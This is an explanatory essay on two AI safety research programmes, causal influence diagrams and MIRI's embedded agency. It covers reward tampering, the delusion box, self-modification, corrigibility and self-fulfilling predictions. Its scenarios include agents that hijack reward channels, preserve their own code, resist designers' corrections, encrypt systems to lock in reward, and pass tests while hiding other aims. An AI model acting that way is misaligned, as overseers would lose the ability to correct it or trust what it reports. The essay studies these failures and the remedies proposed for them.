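# Causal influence diagrams and embedded agency: two theories of agents that developed apart

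## Background: causal diagrams of decisions and the embedded agency problem list

A causal influence diagram (CID) is a drawing of a decision. Its nodes stand for the things relevant to the decision, its arrows run from causes to effects, and special shapes mark the choice and the goal. In *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams*, Everitt, Ortega and colleagues (2019) used these diagrams to work out what an AI system gains by observing or influencing the things around it. The paper has grown into a research programme led from DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, where they worked.

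An agent, as the term is used here, is anything that chooses actions in pursuit of an objective, such as a person, a company or a program. An embedded agent is part of the world it acts on. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2018) lists the open problems that embeddedness creates for theories of rational choice. Demski and Garrabrant were both researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California. Their list reorganised MIRI's older agenda on "agent foundations", the search for the basic concepts needed to understand agents.

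Both papers appeared on arXiv in February 2019. How far the causal work has since touched on, solved or assumed away the problems on MIRI's list depends on how each side sets up its agents. The causal set-up is easier to learn first.

### Causal graphs, interventions and counterfactuals

Everitt and colleagues take their first example from Judea Pearl, the computer scientist whose theory of causality they build on. A burglar or a small earthquake can set off a house alarm, and when the alarm rings, the security company may call. The diagram has four nodes and three arrows: burglar → alarm, earthquake → alarm, and alarm → call. The arrows in such a diagram may never form a loop.

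The missing arrows matter as much as the ones on the page. No arrow runs from burglar to call, so a burglar can bring about a call only by way of the alarm. In terms of probability, the joint distribution over all four variables splits into one factor per node, and each factor depends only on that node's direct causes, its "parents":

P(burglar, earthquake, alarm, call) = P(burglar) × P(earthquake) × P(alarm | burglar, earthquake) × P(call | alarm)

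The graph determines the form of this formula but not the numbers in it. Using the graph alone, a rule called d-separation tells you whether learning the value of one variable can change what you should believe about another, given what you already know. To apply it, you trace every path between the two variables, ignoring the direction of the arrows, and check whether information can pass along any of them.

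In the chain burglar → alarm → call, a phone call is evidence of a burglar, but once you have heard the alarm yourself, the call tells you nothing more about whether there was one. Observing the middle variable of a chain closes the path. The same is true of a fork, where one cause has two effects. Each effect is evidence about the other until you observe the cause. When two arrows meet at the middle variable, observing it opens the path instead. Burglars and earthquakes are independent, so the path burglar → alarm ← earthquake starts out closed. Once the alarm rings, hearing on the radio that there was an earthquake makes a burglar less likely, because the earthquake already explains the alarm. The phone call alone also opens the path, since it is an effect of the alarm.

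Two variables are d-separated when every path between them is closed, and they are then independent in every distribution that fits the graph. If some path is open, they are dependent in at least one such distribution, but not necessarily in all of them.

So far this covers only evidence. Pearl (2009), in *Causal inference in statistics*, argues that causation needs something more, because whether curing a symptom would cure the disease cannot be worked out from a table of how often the two occur together. He adds the intervention, written do(X = x). The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* (2018) defines it as setting a variable by a process that overrides its usual causes and leaves every other mechanism alone. On the graph, this removes the arrows into the variable. Pressing the alarm's test button makes it ring without making a burglar any more likely, so P(burglar |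 do(alarm rings)) is the ordinary probability of a burglar, while P(burglar | alarm rings) is higher. The security company may phone in either case, because the arrows out of the alarm are intact.

The arrows in a causal diagram come partly from judgement. Pearl stresses that every causal conclusion rests on some causal assumption that observational data cannot test, however large the sample. Every result from a causal diagram therefore depends on such an assumption.

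A counterfactual is a question about one particular case. Pearl writes Yₓ(u) for the value that Y would have taken in case u, had X been x. Probabilities are not enough to compute this value. Each variable must be a definite function of its causes and some random background input. Suppose the alarm rings whenever there is a burglar or an earthquake, and the company calls whenever the alarm rings and the operator is awake. Last night there was a burglar but no earthquake, the alarm rang and the company called. Would it have called if the burglar had stayed at home? Since the company called, the operator must have been awake. We keep the operator awake and the earthquake absent, set the burglar to "absent", and recompute the other variables. The alarm stays silent and nobody calls. The intervention do(no burglar) gives a different answer because it averages over all nights, including some with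 earthquakes.

Everitt and colleagues report that the statistician Philip Dawid objected to the functions in 2002 because modellers must pick deterministic relationships about which they may know nothing, and the choice can change the answer to the counterfactual. David Heckerman and Ross Shachter had complained in 1995 that even interventions are sometimes unclear. For example, it is unclear what it would mean to intervene on somebody's sex. They proposed adding explicit decisions to the model, each representing something a person could actually do.

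### Adding a decision and a goal

Decision analysts invented the influence diagram in the mid-1970s, according to *Influence Diagram Retrospective* (Howard and Matheson, 2005). It spared them awkward work with decision trees, which grow exponentially with the number of variables. Howard and Matheson's original paper, reprinted as *Influence Diagrams* (2005), recommends the diagram as a problem description that a computer can process and a person without technical training can follow.

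An influence diagram is a graph like the one for the alarm, with two new kinds of node. A decision node, usually drawn as a square, is a variable that the agent sets. A utility node, drawn as a diamond or an octagon, holds a number that the agent tries to maximize. All other nodes are chance nodes. Arrows into a decision node, usually dotted, are called information links and show what the agent knows when it chooses. In a *causal* influence diagram, all other arrows represent cause and effect.

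Everitt and colleagues illustrate this with a machine learning system that recommends a daily calorie intake. The decision is the recommendation and the utility is the user's fitness. Fitness depends on calories and physical activity, but the system can observe only the step count from a fitness tracker, not activity itself. Activity forms a fork, with one arrow to the step count and one to fitness. The step count is useful to the system because this path is open.

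A policy is a rule for choosing. Formally it is a probability π(a | o) for each action a, given the observation o that arrives along the information links. Its expected utility averages over what the agent might see and what it would then do:

V(π) = Σₒ P(o) Σₐ π(a | o) E[U | o, a]

Here E[U | o, a] is the average utility of taking action a after observation o, where U is the sum of the utility nodes if there are several. An optimal policy maximizes V. As an illustration with invented numbers, suppose the user is active on half of all days, the step count indicates the day's activity correctly four times out of five, and fitness is worth 1 when the calories match the activity and 0 otherwise. Then V is 0.5 for a policy that always recommends the large dinner and 0.8 for one that follows the tracker.

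The smallest diagram that looks like reinforcement learning, in which an AI system learns from rewards, has four nodes. Everitt, Carey and colleagues describe it in *Progress on Causal Influence Diagrams*. S1 is the state of the world at the start, A1 is the agent's action, S2 is the state afterwards, and R2 is the reward. Arrows run from S1 and A1 to S2, because the next state depends on both, and from S2 to R2. A dotted link from S1 to A1 shows that the agent knows the starting state when it acts. The diagram specifies what the agent decides, what it is trying to achieve, what it knows, and how the environment is structured, without using any numbers. From such diagrams, one can derive what the agent would gain by observing or controlling each node, using definitions that the group revised between 2019 and 2021.

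An important detail of the formalism is that decision nodes have no probability distribution, so decisions come from outside the model. Every chance node and utility node, by contrast, has a distribution that ties it to its parents.

### Alexei, Emmy and the ideal agent

Demski and Garrabrant introduce embedded agency with two characters, Alexei and Emmy. Alexei is playing a video game, and he interacts with it only by seeing the screen and pressing the buttons. He can think of the game as a function from button presses to results, so he can choose well by trying out inputs in his head and picking the best. He is bigger than the game in the sense that he could hold all of it in his mind, and he never has to think about himself because nothing that happens in the game can reach his brain. Emmy lives in the world she is trying to change, with no screen between them, and is made of the same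 stuff. That world is much bigger than she is and may include other people who are trying to predict her. She consists of parts, which she or something else could alter.

Alexei is a dualistic agent and Emmy is an embedded one. Garriga Alonso (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, a talk at Cambridge with the same title as the MIRI write-up, explained the difference in terms of hardware. Most theories of agency place the decision-maker outside the world, where the world cannot affect it. But a decision-making algorithm runs on a brain or a computer, which is part of the world, and changes to that hardware can change the algorithm.

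The purest dualistic agent is AIXI, a mathematical ideal proposed by the computer scientist Marcus Hutter. AIXI starts with every environment that a computer program could generate and gives each one a prior weight. An environment gets more weight if a universal computer is more likely to generate it when running a program chosen by coin flips, which favours short programs. AIXI then updates on what it observes by Bayes' rule and takes the action with the highest expected future reward. It is an extremely good predictor. If a hypothesis starts with weight w, AIXI's total prediction loss never exceeds that hypothesis's loss by more than log(1/w). For a hypothesis with a prior weight of one in 1,024, the difference is therefore at most ten bits over any length of time.

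The guarantee covers prediction. Demski and Garrabrant point out that the known optimality results for AIXI's *actions* also require realizability, the assumption that the true environment is among the agent's hypotheses. This assumption is harmless for Alexei, but it fails almost by definition for an embedded agent, because the true environment contains the agent. AIXI is not computable and all its hypotheses are, so none of them can contain AIXI.

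Demski and Garrabrant accept idealised agents that nobody means to run, even ones that would take forever to compute anything, as long as they face the same problems as real agents. They argue that AIXI doesn't, because it gets its results by being far larger than what it has to understand, whereas Emmy's difficulties start from being smaller.

### Four kinds of trouble for Emmy

The 2018 list sorts these difficulties into four areas.

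The first problem is decision theory. Alexei compares actions by plugging each one into the game, but Emmy has nothing to plug them into. If she knows her own workings well, she may even know in advance what she will do, which makes it strange to ask what would happen if she did something else. The standard demonstration is the five-and-ten problem, in which a formal reasoner takes $5 when it could have had $10. One remedy is for the agent to take every action occasionally, at random, and learn from the results. Demski and Garrabrant respond with an example in which an applicant for a security guard job faces an interviewer who is a superb judge of character or can read the applicant's source code. A theft committed as a random experiment may well be profitable, because the interviewer could not foresee it or does not think a freak event worth punishing. But an applicant who steals routinely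 won't get the job. The applicant therefore learns from its experiments that stealing is profitable, which is false if it acts on that lesson by stealing routinely.

A causal graph shows what went wrong. The applicant's character is a fork, with one arrow to the theft and another to the interviewer's verdict. A random experiment is an intervention that breaks the arrow from character to theft, so the harmful correlation between theft and verdict disappears from the data.

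The second area, embedded world-models, is about how an agent can represent a world that is too big to fit in its head and that includes the agent itself. If the builders of a road look at your map of it and deliberately build something different, no map you draw will be right. Two rock-paper-scissors players who can both predict their opponent face the same problem, and if each tries to do it by simulating the other, neither simulation ever finishes. Benya Fallenstein, Jessica Taylor and Paul Christiano made progress on this in 2015. They showed how a device they called a reflective oracle can answer questions about machines that use the same oracle, by answering at random where a definite answer would lead to contradiction. Agents with such an oracle can reason about each other as ordinary parts of the environment, but they still need unlimited computing power, which makes them closer to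 AIXI than to Emmy.

The third area is robust delegation. An agent that is not clever enough for its task will look for help from something cleverer, whether a tool, a successor, or its own future self after more learning. It then has to make sure that this helper pursues the same goal. Usually the best it can do is hand over a measure of the goal, and by Goodhart's law a measure tends to stop tracking the goal once someone optimises it hard. Some of these failures are causal confusions like the one in the alarm example, such as carrying an umbrella to make it rain because umbrellas and rain occur together.

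Other problems come from searching too well. The best-scoring option out of millions is likely to be one whose score is badly off. In 2015, Taylor proposed limiting the search with a quantilizer. Suppose there is a trusted distribution over actions for which the score overestimates the true value by at most c on average. A quantilizer draws at random from the top-scoring fraction f of that distribution. At worst, all the overestimation is in that fraction, so the expected overestimate is at most c/f. With c = 0.01, keeping the best tenth of actions caps the expected error at 0.1, and keeping the best thousandth caps it at 10, which may be no protection at all. Demski and Garrabrant like the idea but doubt that it is enough. Nobody has explained where trusted distributions come from, and lowering f seems to improve performance until things go wrong. A quantilizer also has no particular reason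 to build successors that are quantilizers.

The last area is subsystem alignment, which concerns conflict inside the agent. Solving a hard problem often involves searching a large space of possible programs, as machine learning does, and some of those programs may be optimisers with aims of their own. Such a program could behave well for as long as someone is testing it. Demski and Garrabrant examine whether longer testing would help by considering programs that should print 1 forever and must never print 0. Among the programs of a given length, some print 1 for a very long time and then print 0. To be certain that a program will never do this, you would have to watch it for as long as the slowest of these failures takes. That time, a form of the Busy Beaver function, grows faster with program length than any computable function. The average time does too, because the number of programs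 grows only exponentially with length, and dividing by an exponential isn't enough to make the growth computable. The argument applies only to testing from the outside, and not to someone who could read and understand the program, so it also supports making AI systems legible.

Demski and Garrabrant present the problems on the list as puzzles, not as forecasts that some future AI will cause a disaster because it is bad at counterfactuals. They worry more generally that the usual concepts of agency fail when applied to Emmy, and that engineers who still use those concepts to build very capable systems will be in a bad position. It would take a long argument to settle whether engineers need better concepts to build such systems safely, and Demski and Garrabrant say they have not made it.

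### The designer's view and the view from inside

People working on the two theories had some contact. Everitt presented the causal work to Cambridge's engineering department on 25 January 2019, in *Observation and Intervention Incentives in Causal Influence Diagrams* (Everitt, 2019). Garriga Alonso gave the talk on embedded agency in the same department five days later. In their paper, Everitt and colleagues thank an Adria Garriga for discussions or comments. They also thank Christiano, one of the inventors of the reflective oracle.

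The two programmes differ in whether they view an agent from outside or from inside. The designer of a CID works from outside, choosing which node is the decision, leaving it without a distribution, and comparing the policies that might fill the gap. Demski and Garrabrant describe the same step but treat it as part of the problem. If you can consider putting different agents into a decision problem, they write, you have already carved the universe into an agent and a remainder with an agent-shaped hole, "which is most of the work". Emmy would have to do this carving herself, from inside, and she cannot observe her functional relationship to her surroundings.

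A designer can often separate an agent from its environment easily. An engineer choosing between two ways of training a system stands outside it, knows roughly where its inputs and outputs are, and can swap one policy for another on paper. But the engineer can still get the diagram wrong. Everitt and colleagues mention a 2014 demonstration in which a sequence of button presses made the game *Super Mario World* run arbitrary code. A diagram of that game with arrows only from the buttons to Mario and from Mario to the score would omit the arrow from the buttons to the program that keeps the score. Even in Alexei's game, then, button presses may affect more than the game world. Everitt and colleagues also list as a limitation that someone must know the diagram before the method can start. They assume perfectly rational agents, and they note that incentives often depend on what an agent believes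 as much as on how things are.

The limitation most relevant to Emmy concerns decision theory. Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that their diagrams in effect assume causal decision theory, under which an agent judges an action only by what it causes. They add that not all agents reason this way, and that a different theory of incentives may be possible for those that don't. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) formalizes such an agent and shows it next to its dualistic counterpart, the "decoupled" agent, which treats the environment as separate from itself. The "embedded" agent has hypotheses about whole universes, which generate its own actions as well as its observations. It evaluates an action by conditioning on it, asking what it should expect to see given that it takes that action. A job applicant who reasoned this way would treat stealing as evidence of being a thief,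 and would expect a good judge of character to have noticed. In a CID, no information flows backwards out of a decision node, so a choice is never evidence about the agent who makes it.

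## Before 2019: the shared study of agents that corrupt their own reward

Both programmes drew on earlier work on a weakness of AIXI. AIXI receives its reward as part of what it observes, so its best plan may be to take control of the reward signal and ignore what its designers meant to reward. Researchers call this wireheading, after experiments in which rats could stimulate their own brains' pleasure centres through an electrode.

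### The delusion box

Ring and Orseau (2011), in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, gave the problem a mathematical form. They split the environment into an inner environment, which produces observations, and a "delusion box", through which every observation passes before reaching the agent. Each action has two parts, one for the inner environment and one that programs the box. At first the box passes observations on unchanged, but the agent can program it to show anything. According to LessWrong's *Delusion Box*, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, had earlier made a similar argument about AIXI.

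Suppose a reward-seeking agent assigns probability p to such a box existing, and expects an average reward of r if the box exists but the agent doesn't use it. If it programs the box to show the maximum reward of 1, it expects at least p. If it leaves the box alone, it expects at most p × r + (1 − p), even assuming it would get the maximum reward if there were no box. So it will use the box if p is greater than 1/(2 − r), which is two-thirds when r = 0.5.

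Agents without a reward signal can cheat too. Ring and Orseau's goal-seeking agent judges success by its observations, so it makes the delusion box display success. Their prediction-seeking agent tries to predict its next observation, so it makes the box show something predictable. Only the knowledge-seeking agent avoids constant use of the box, because it can learn nothing about the outside world from a box running its own program. Ring and Orseau concluded that knowledge-seeking might be the best basis for general AI. But such an agent values only information, and not anything else its designers want.

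They then let the environment read and rewrite the agent's program. In a simplified case, the environment can replace the program only with a "simpleton" that always sets the box to zero reward. A reward-seeking agent with a working box then gets full reward for exactly as long as its program stays intact, so it behaves like an agent whose only goal is to preserve its own code. Because it has to fake only the reward, it can still use its other observations to spot threats.

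MIRI followed this work. Luke Muehlhauser, then its director, asked about the result in MIRI's *Laurent Orseau on Artificial General Intelligence* (2013), an interview.

### An agent that its world computes

In the 2011 model, an outside device with unlimited power still ran the agent's program. Orseau and Ring (2012), in *Space-Time Embedded Intelligence*, got rid of it in stages. They begin with an agent that chooses, along with each action, the program it will run next. Then they move its program and memory into the environment, so that the agent only proposes its next program and the environment determines what that program will actually be. Finally, the environment does the computing as well. Separate actions and observations drop out of the equations. What remains is a sequence of agent states π₁, π₂ and so on, with the value

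V(π₁…πₜ₋₁) = Σ ρ(πₜ | π₁…πₜ₋₁) × [γₜ u(π₁…πₜ) + V(π₁…πₜ)]

The sum runs over all possible next states πₜ. The environment produces each with probability ρ, u is the utility of the sequence so far, and γₜ is the weight given to time t. The best agent is the starting program π₁ with the highest value among programs up to some maximum length.

One of their examples uses the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off by fixed rules. The agent starts as a square of cells containing a critical pattern, its "heart", and earns a reward of 1 for every step the heart survives. Moving patterns called gliders can come in from outside and destroy the heart, so a good starting square needs some way to avoid them. Once the grid is running, the boundary between the agent and everything else may blur or disappear.

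This agent is much like Emmy, since it is made of the same stuff as its world and the world can change or kill it. But Emmy has to choose from inside the world, while here, as Orseau and Ring acknowledge, only whoever picks π₁ makes a real choice, and those programmers are themselves part of the environment. The framework also avoids self-reference by ranking all the programs by how well they do. The top-ranked program reasons about itself to whatever extent helps it do well, but the framework doesn't explain how it would do so.

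Fallenstein and Nate Soares, both at MIRI, took up that question. According to MIRI's *New paper* (2014), they started from Orseau and Ring's framework and asked what happens when an agent treats its future selves as an ordinary part of the environment. In a model based on formal logic, one naive approach let the agent put off an important task forever. "Embedded Agency" later included this "procrastination paradox" in the robust delegation problem, since an agent that trusts its future selves without good reason can always leave the task to them.

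### Judging the future by today's goal

*Learning What to Value* (Dewey, 2011) proposed a remedy for wireheading in the same year that the delusion box appeared. The remedy was the observation-utility maximizer, an agent that uses its current evaluator to score the expected outcomes of its plans.

A cleaning robot might have an evaluator that issues 1 for a clean room and 0 for a dirty one. The robot could clean the room, or it could rewire the evaluator to issue 1 every time. A reward-seeking robot predicts which numbers the evaluator will issue, so rewiring looks at least as good as cleaning. Dewey's robot predicts what will happen and scores that prediction with the current evaluator, which gives a dirty room 0 even if the robot would have rewired the evaluator by then.

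But an internal goal isn't enough. Ring and Orseau's goal-seeker had one and still used the delusion box, because its goal depended only on its observations. The evaluation also has to depend on the actions that led to those observations. MIRI's *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics* cites Dewey together with Ring and Orseau on reward hijacking, and assumes instead that an advanced AI would have a utility function over states of affairs.

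An agent might also tamper with its goal. In *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016) studied agents that can replace their own utility function at any step. Their example is a chess program that enters its moves as text and gets a reward for winning. A bug lets it enter a command that sets its utility to 1 whatever happens. Whether the program uses the bug depends on how it calculates the value of a plan.

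A "hedonistic" agent scores each future moment by the goal it will have at that moment. The command gives it a score of 1 at every step, the highest possible total, so it enters the command and has no further reason to play well. An "ignorant" agent scores the future by its current goal but assumes its current policy will keep choosing the moves. It is indifferent to the command and may damage itself by accident. Everitt and colleagues note that agents built on a dualistic view of the world are typically ignorant in this sense.

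A "realistic" agent also judges outcomes by its current goal, but it predicts that a modified version of itself would play differently, and therefore worse, so it doesn't use the command. Everitt and colleagues proved that if such an agent starts with an optimal policy, any policy it later switches to will still choose actions that are optimal for the original goal.

The proof assumes that the agent knows which of its actions will modify it. An agent that protects its goal will also protect a wrong one, and will resist designers who try to correct it. The 2016 paper cites work by Soares and others on this problem, known as corrigibility. The theorem also does not cover what the agent observes, so a realistic chess program might still hack the chessboard software to report wins that never happened.

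### Corrupt rewards as a decision process

Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017), in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, dealt with false reports of this kind. The team included both Orseau and Hutter, the inventor of AIXI. They start from the Markov decision process, the standard model of reinforcement learning. It has a set of states, a probability T(s′ | s, a) of moving from state s to state s′ after action a, and a true reward Ṙ(s) between 0 and 1 for each state. Their corrupt reward version adds a corruption function C. The agent never sees the true reward, only

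R̂(s) = C(s, Ṙ(s))

In an uncorrupted state, the true reward and the observed reward are equal. In a boat-racing game, a real AI agent scored highly by circling in a lagoon and hitting the same targets repeatedly while losing every race. An imagined household robot discovers that standing in the shower short-circuits its reward sensor and gives it the maximum reward. The model covers both cases, along with deliberate wireheading. It measures an agent by its regret, which is how much less true reward it collects than an agent that knows exactly which process it is in.

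If the true reward function Ṙ and the corruption function C are unrestricted, no agent can do well in every world. Each world has a counterpart in which every true reward r becomes 1 − r and the corruption function changes so that the observed rewards stay the same. An agent can't tell the two worlds apart, so it acts the same way in both. Over t steps, its true rewards in the two worlds add up to t, so in at least one of them it earns no more than t/2.

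If the agent collects G in the first world, where the best possible total is M and the worst is m, its regret there is M − G. In the mirror world it collects t − G and the best possible total is t − m, so its regret is G − m. The two regrets add up to M − m, so at least one of them is at least half of that. Applying this to the world with the largest gap between M and m shows that any agent's worst-case regret is at least half that of the worst possible agent. Even if the robot suspects that the shower reward is false, it cannot rule out that the false reward is the one for baking cakes.

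Further progress requires an assumption about the corruption. Everitt and colleagues suppose that at most q states are corrupt. To make the task easy, they also suppose that the agent can reach every state and stay there, and that high rewards are common. Even after visiting every state, an agent that treats the observed reward purely as evidence about the true one still settles on whichever state looks best. But corrupting two states is enough to produce the same observations in a world where that state is almost worthless and the truly best state looks like the worst. With 100 states at risk of corruption, both this agent and an ordinary reward maximizer lose 0.99 out of a possible 1 per step.

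To limit the damage, Everitt and colleagues adapt Taylor's quantilizer. Their agent visits every state, picks one at random from those with an observed reward of at least δ, and stays there. With the right δ, its average loss per step is at most 1 − (1 − √(q/n))², where n is the number of states and q is the number that are corrupt. If one state in a thousand is corrupt, this bound is about 0.06.

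They tested this on a grid of 25 tiles. One tile showed a reward of 1, but its true reward was 0. There were one, two or four goal tiles, each with a shown and true reward of 0.9, and empty tiles gave 0.1. Each agent ran 100 times, for a million steps each time. They compared the quantilizers with Q-learning, a standard method that learns how much reward to expect from each action, and with a "softmax" version of it that chooses more randomly. The table shows the average true reward.

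| Agent | 1 goal tile | 2 goal tiles | 4 goal tiles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | 0.009 | 0.031 | 0.009 |
| Softmax Q-learning | 0.035 | 0.074 | 0.111 |
| Quantilizer, δ = 0.2 | 0.378 | 0.594 | 0.738 |
| Quantilizer, δ = 0.5 | 0.133 | 0.621 | 0.666 |
| Quantilizer, δ = 0.8 | 0.049 | 0.504 | 0.765 |

Q-learning spent almost all its time on the false tile. By observed reward, which averaged about 0.92, it did as well as the quantilizers did with four goal tiles. The quantilizers' results varied widely from run to run, as expected of an agent that draws a tile and stays on it. With a single goal tile, the strictest threshold hardly helped. The grid is also small enough to explore completely, unlike real environments.

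### Decoupled feedback

In ordinary reinforcement learning, an agent learns a state's reward only by being in that state. If a corrupt state shows a high reward, the agent has no other observation to check it against. The 2017 paper's alternative is decoupled feedback, in which an agent in state s may receive a report R̂ₛ(s′) of the reward in a different state s′.

Suppose there are two states, at most one of them corrupt, and the agent gets the same report from each: the first state is worth 0 and the second is worth 1. The report could be wrong only if both states were corrupt, so it must be right. An ordinary agent sees only the reward of the state it is in, so it would see 0 in the first state and 1 in the second. It could rule out only that the true values are the other way round.

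An agent can learn a state's true reward if it gets reports about it from at least one state known to be safe, or from more than 2q states, where q is the maximum number of corrupt states. In the second case a majority vote is enough, because most reports are correct and correct reports always agree. With three corrupt states, for example, at least four out of seven reports are correct. If either condition holds for every state, the average regret of the agent that treats rewards as evidence falls to zero over time.

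Everitt and colleagues looked for sources of such reports. Stories can describe almost any situation from almost anywhere, and a supervisor in a laboratory can carefully assess what a robot did elsewhere. Watching people act is less reliable, because their actions mostly give information about states they can easily reach. In one constructed example, an agent misreads whatever a person does in a certain state as a wish to be in that state, so it stays there forever.

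The theorem works for corruption that depends on where the agent is, as with a faulty sensor. The vote would fail if the supervisor had the same bias everywhere. The model also keeps the corruption function fixed. Everitt and colleagues list the case where the agent can influence it, for example by building a delusion box, as an open question, so they had not solved Ring and Orseau's original problem.

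### Stable pointers to value

Demski and Garrabrant discuss this literature under robust delegation. In their example, the programmers reward AIXI by pressing a button whenever they approve of its behaviour, so AIXI will try to take control of the button. The programmers could build the button into the agent as a black box, perhaps one intelligent enough to punish attempts to modify it, but an agent that understands its situation will still be motivated to take over the box. Demski and Garrabrant find it striking that the agent keeps working against every such defence against wireheading, whereas Dewey's agent does not have this problem.

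That leaves the problem of specifying the goal. Dewey's agent can learn the goal over time, starting from people's assumptions about what it might be. But to learn what humans want, the agent first has to identify the humans, and object recognition that is good only in a statistical sense could lead back to wireheading. Even an agent that correctly locates value in people might change them to make their preferences much easier to satisfy, which is the human manipulation problem. For example, it might give them a drug that makes them care only about taking the drug. Demski and Garrabrant would like a "stable pointer" to value, an indirect reference to what people value that doesn't encourage the agent to hack whatever it refers to.

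Demski and Garrabrant cite the 2017 paper to show that the design of the feedback loop makes an enormous difference, and they reproduce its comparison of standard and decoupled feedback. They see the challenge as putting the original, less capable agent into the loop in the right way. Decoupling helps with false reports, but it assumes that an uncorrupted report is correct, and a human supervisor may not know enough to judge a much more capable system. One proposal is to simulate many copies of the supervisor, which would divide a hard problem among themselves. The copies would then have to avoid starting harmful computations of their own, so Demski and Garrabrant regard this problem as unsolved too.

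### Causal graphs without decisions

Everitt and Hutter (2018), in *The Alignment Problem for Bayesian History-Based Reinforcement Learners*, brought causal graphs to the subject. They thank Pedro Ortega, who later co-wrote the first paper on causal influence diagrams, for help with the graphs. To model embedded agents, which their environment can affect through more than their observations, they add a node for the agent's policy at each time step:

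πₜ₊₁ = f(πₜ, sₜ, aₜ)

The next policy depends on the current policy, the state of the world and the agent's action. The realistic and ignorant agents of 2016 correspond to two different interventions on the policy. For the realistic agent, the intervention sets the policy now and lets later events change it, while for the ignorant agent it fixes the policy for all future steps, because an agent that overlooks self-modification in effect assumes its policy won't change.

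Everitt and Hutter look for possible failures at each node of the graph. They ask whether each function could be wrong from the start or change later, and whether each signal could mislead the agent or fall under its control. In one scenario, an automated system administrator notices a variable in the computer's memory that matches its reward perfectly. It raises the variable far beyond the normal range and begins encrypting the system so that nobody can lower it. The graph represents this tampering as an arrow from the agent's action to the reward signal.

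Their remedy for this case, "simulation optimization", works much like Dewey's. The agent predicts possible futures and evaluates them with its current reward function, so it gains nothing by changing later rewards or reward functions. Everitt's group later developed this approach as current-reward-function optimization. The delusion box remains a danger because the agent can still gain by corrupting its observations.

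Everitt and Hutter coloured the arrows by hand, green for the influence that the designer intended and red for possible unintended influence. A red arrow shows that the agent may be able to affect something. The graph can't show whether the agent would benefit from doing so, because it has no special nodes for the agent's choices and goals. They had to settle that separately, with formal arguments about particular utility functions. They also assumed that actions and observations have objective definitions, and warned that subtle errors could arise if the agent and its designer define them differently. The influence diagrams of 2019 added nodes for choices and goals but didn't give the decision a distribution, whereas the 2018 graph had included causes of the agent's policy.

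## 2019 to 2021: reading an agent's incentives from a causal diagram

In their 2019 paper, Everitt and colleagues use the new nodes for choices and goals to examine an agent's incentives for each variable in a diagram. They say the agent has an observation incentive if it would do better by being able to see the variable before deciding, and an intervention incentive if it would do better by being able to set the variable as it liked.

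### What an agent would like to know

To test for an observation incentive on a variable X, take the same decision problem twice, once with an information link from X to the decision D and once without. The agent has the incentive if its best policy earns more with the link:

V*(with X → D) > V*(without X → D)

Since the decision D has no distribution, adding a link from X to D changes only which policies the agent can choose from. X can't be an effect of D, because the link would then create a loop.

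The graph alone shows whether the agent could have an observation incentive on X. Some choice of probabilities creates this incentive if and only if there is an open path between X and a utility node that D can affect, when D and the agent's other observations are treated as known.

In the calorie example, the fitness tracker might also display a walking distance estimated from the step count. Every path from that estimate to fitness runs through the step count, which the system has already seen, so the estimate is useless. Physical activity passes the test even though the system can't see it. An incentive on a hidden variable suggests that the agent will try to infer it from what it does see, or will find a way to observe it that the designer didn't plan.

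Everitt and colleagues also apply the test to discrimination. Berkeley once admitted a larger share of male applicants than female applicants because women applied to more competitive departments. Two universities could both consider an applicant's choice of department but no other information related to gender. One wants to fill each department with the right number of students, while the other covertly wants to change the balance of men and women. The arrows from gender to admission are the same in both diagrams, but only the second university can have an observation incentive on gender, because only its goal depends on gender.

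### What an agent would like to change

An agent has an intervention incentive on X if it could get more utility by choosing X's mechanism along with its own policy. The new mechanism can use only X's existing causes, but it can combine them in any way. For instance, the agent could make a sensor more accurate or force it to give a constant reading.

The graphical test checks for a directed path from X to a utility node after deleting the information links from observations that fail the observation test, since some optimal policy ignores them. The path may bypass the decision, as it does for physical activity, which affects fitness directly. It may also run through the decision, as it does for tracker firmware, which would improve the user's fitness only by giving the system a more accurate step count to act on.

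The incentives to observe something and to influence it usually occur together, but not always. Dirty gym clothes are evidence of exercise, so the system would benefit from observing them, but it would gain nothing by making them dirty.

### Answers that make themselves true

The main safety example in the 2019 paper is a question-answering system that earns a reward when its answer turns out to be correct. Its answers can affect the world through the people who read them, although such systems had seemed fairly safe because they can act only by answering. In the diagram, one arrow runs from the answer to the state of the world and another from there to the reward, so the system may have an intervention incentive on the state of the world.

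Suppose someone asks a system whether a company will go bankrupt this week. Using invented numbers, say the company has a 10% chance of failing if the system predicts survival, but a 95% chance if it predicts bankruptcy, because investors lose confidence. Predicting survival is then correct 90% of the time and predicting bankruptcy 95%, so a system rewarded for accuracy will predict bankruptcy and probably cause it.

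Stuart Armstrong proposed a remedy in 2017, the counterfactual oracle. After submitting a question, the operators flip a biased coin. On heads, they read the answer and give the system a reward of zero whatever happens. On tails, nobody reads the answer until the operators know the truth and have rewarded the system with 1 for a correct answer or −1 for a wrong one. In the causal diagram, heads removes the arrows into the reward, and tails removes the arrow from the answer to the world. The system cannot gain by changing the world in either case. A bankruptcy forecast now affects the reward only when nobody has read it, and then it is correct 10% of the time, so the system predicts survival.

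The remedy works only if the system does not know how the coin landed, since it would have no incentive to answer well if it knew the reward was zero. The system also forecasts what would happen if nobody read its answer, so the forecast may be wrong once somebody does.

Demski and Garrabrant's road builders, who look at your map and build something different, raise a similar problem, because the prediction is part of the world it describes. The counterfactual oracle avoids this by rewarding only answers that nobody sees. Engineers who control the experiment can do this, but it doesn't explain how an embedded agent should predict a world that reacts to its predictions.

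### Wishes and incentives

Carey, Langlois and colleagues (2020), in *The Incentives that Shape Behaviour*, pointed out a flaw in these definitions, under which an agent can have incentives that can't affect anything it does. A chess program would always gain from its opponent's immediate resignation, so it has an intervention incentive on resignation even if no move could bring it about. A pilot has an observation incentive on altitude even when the altitude sensor is beyond repair.

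In the September 2019 revision of the first paper, Everitt and colleagues partly anticipated this. They explain that they avoided the term "control incentive" because it should apply only to things the agent can influence, and they note that people may wish gravity were weaker but can't do much about it. Their criterion still counted such wishes.

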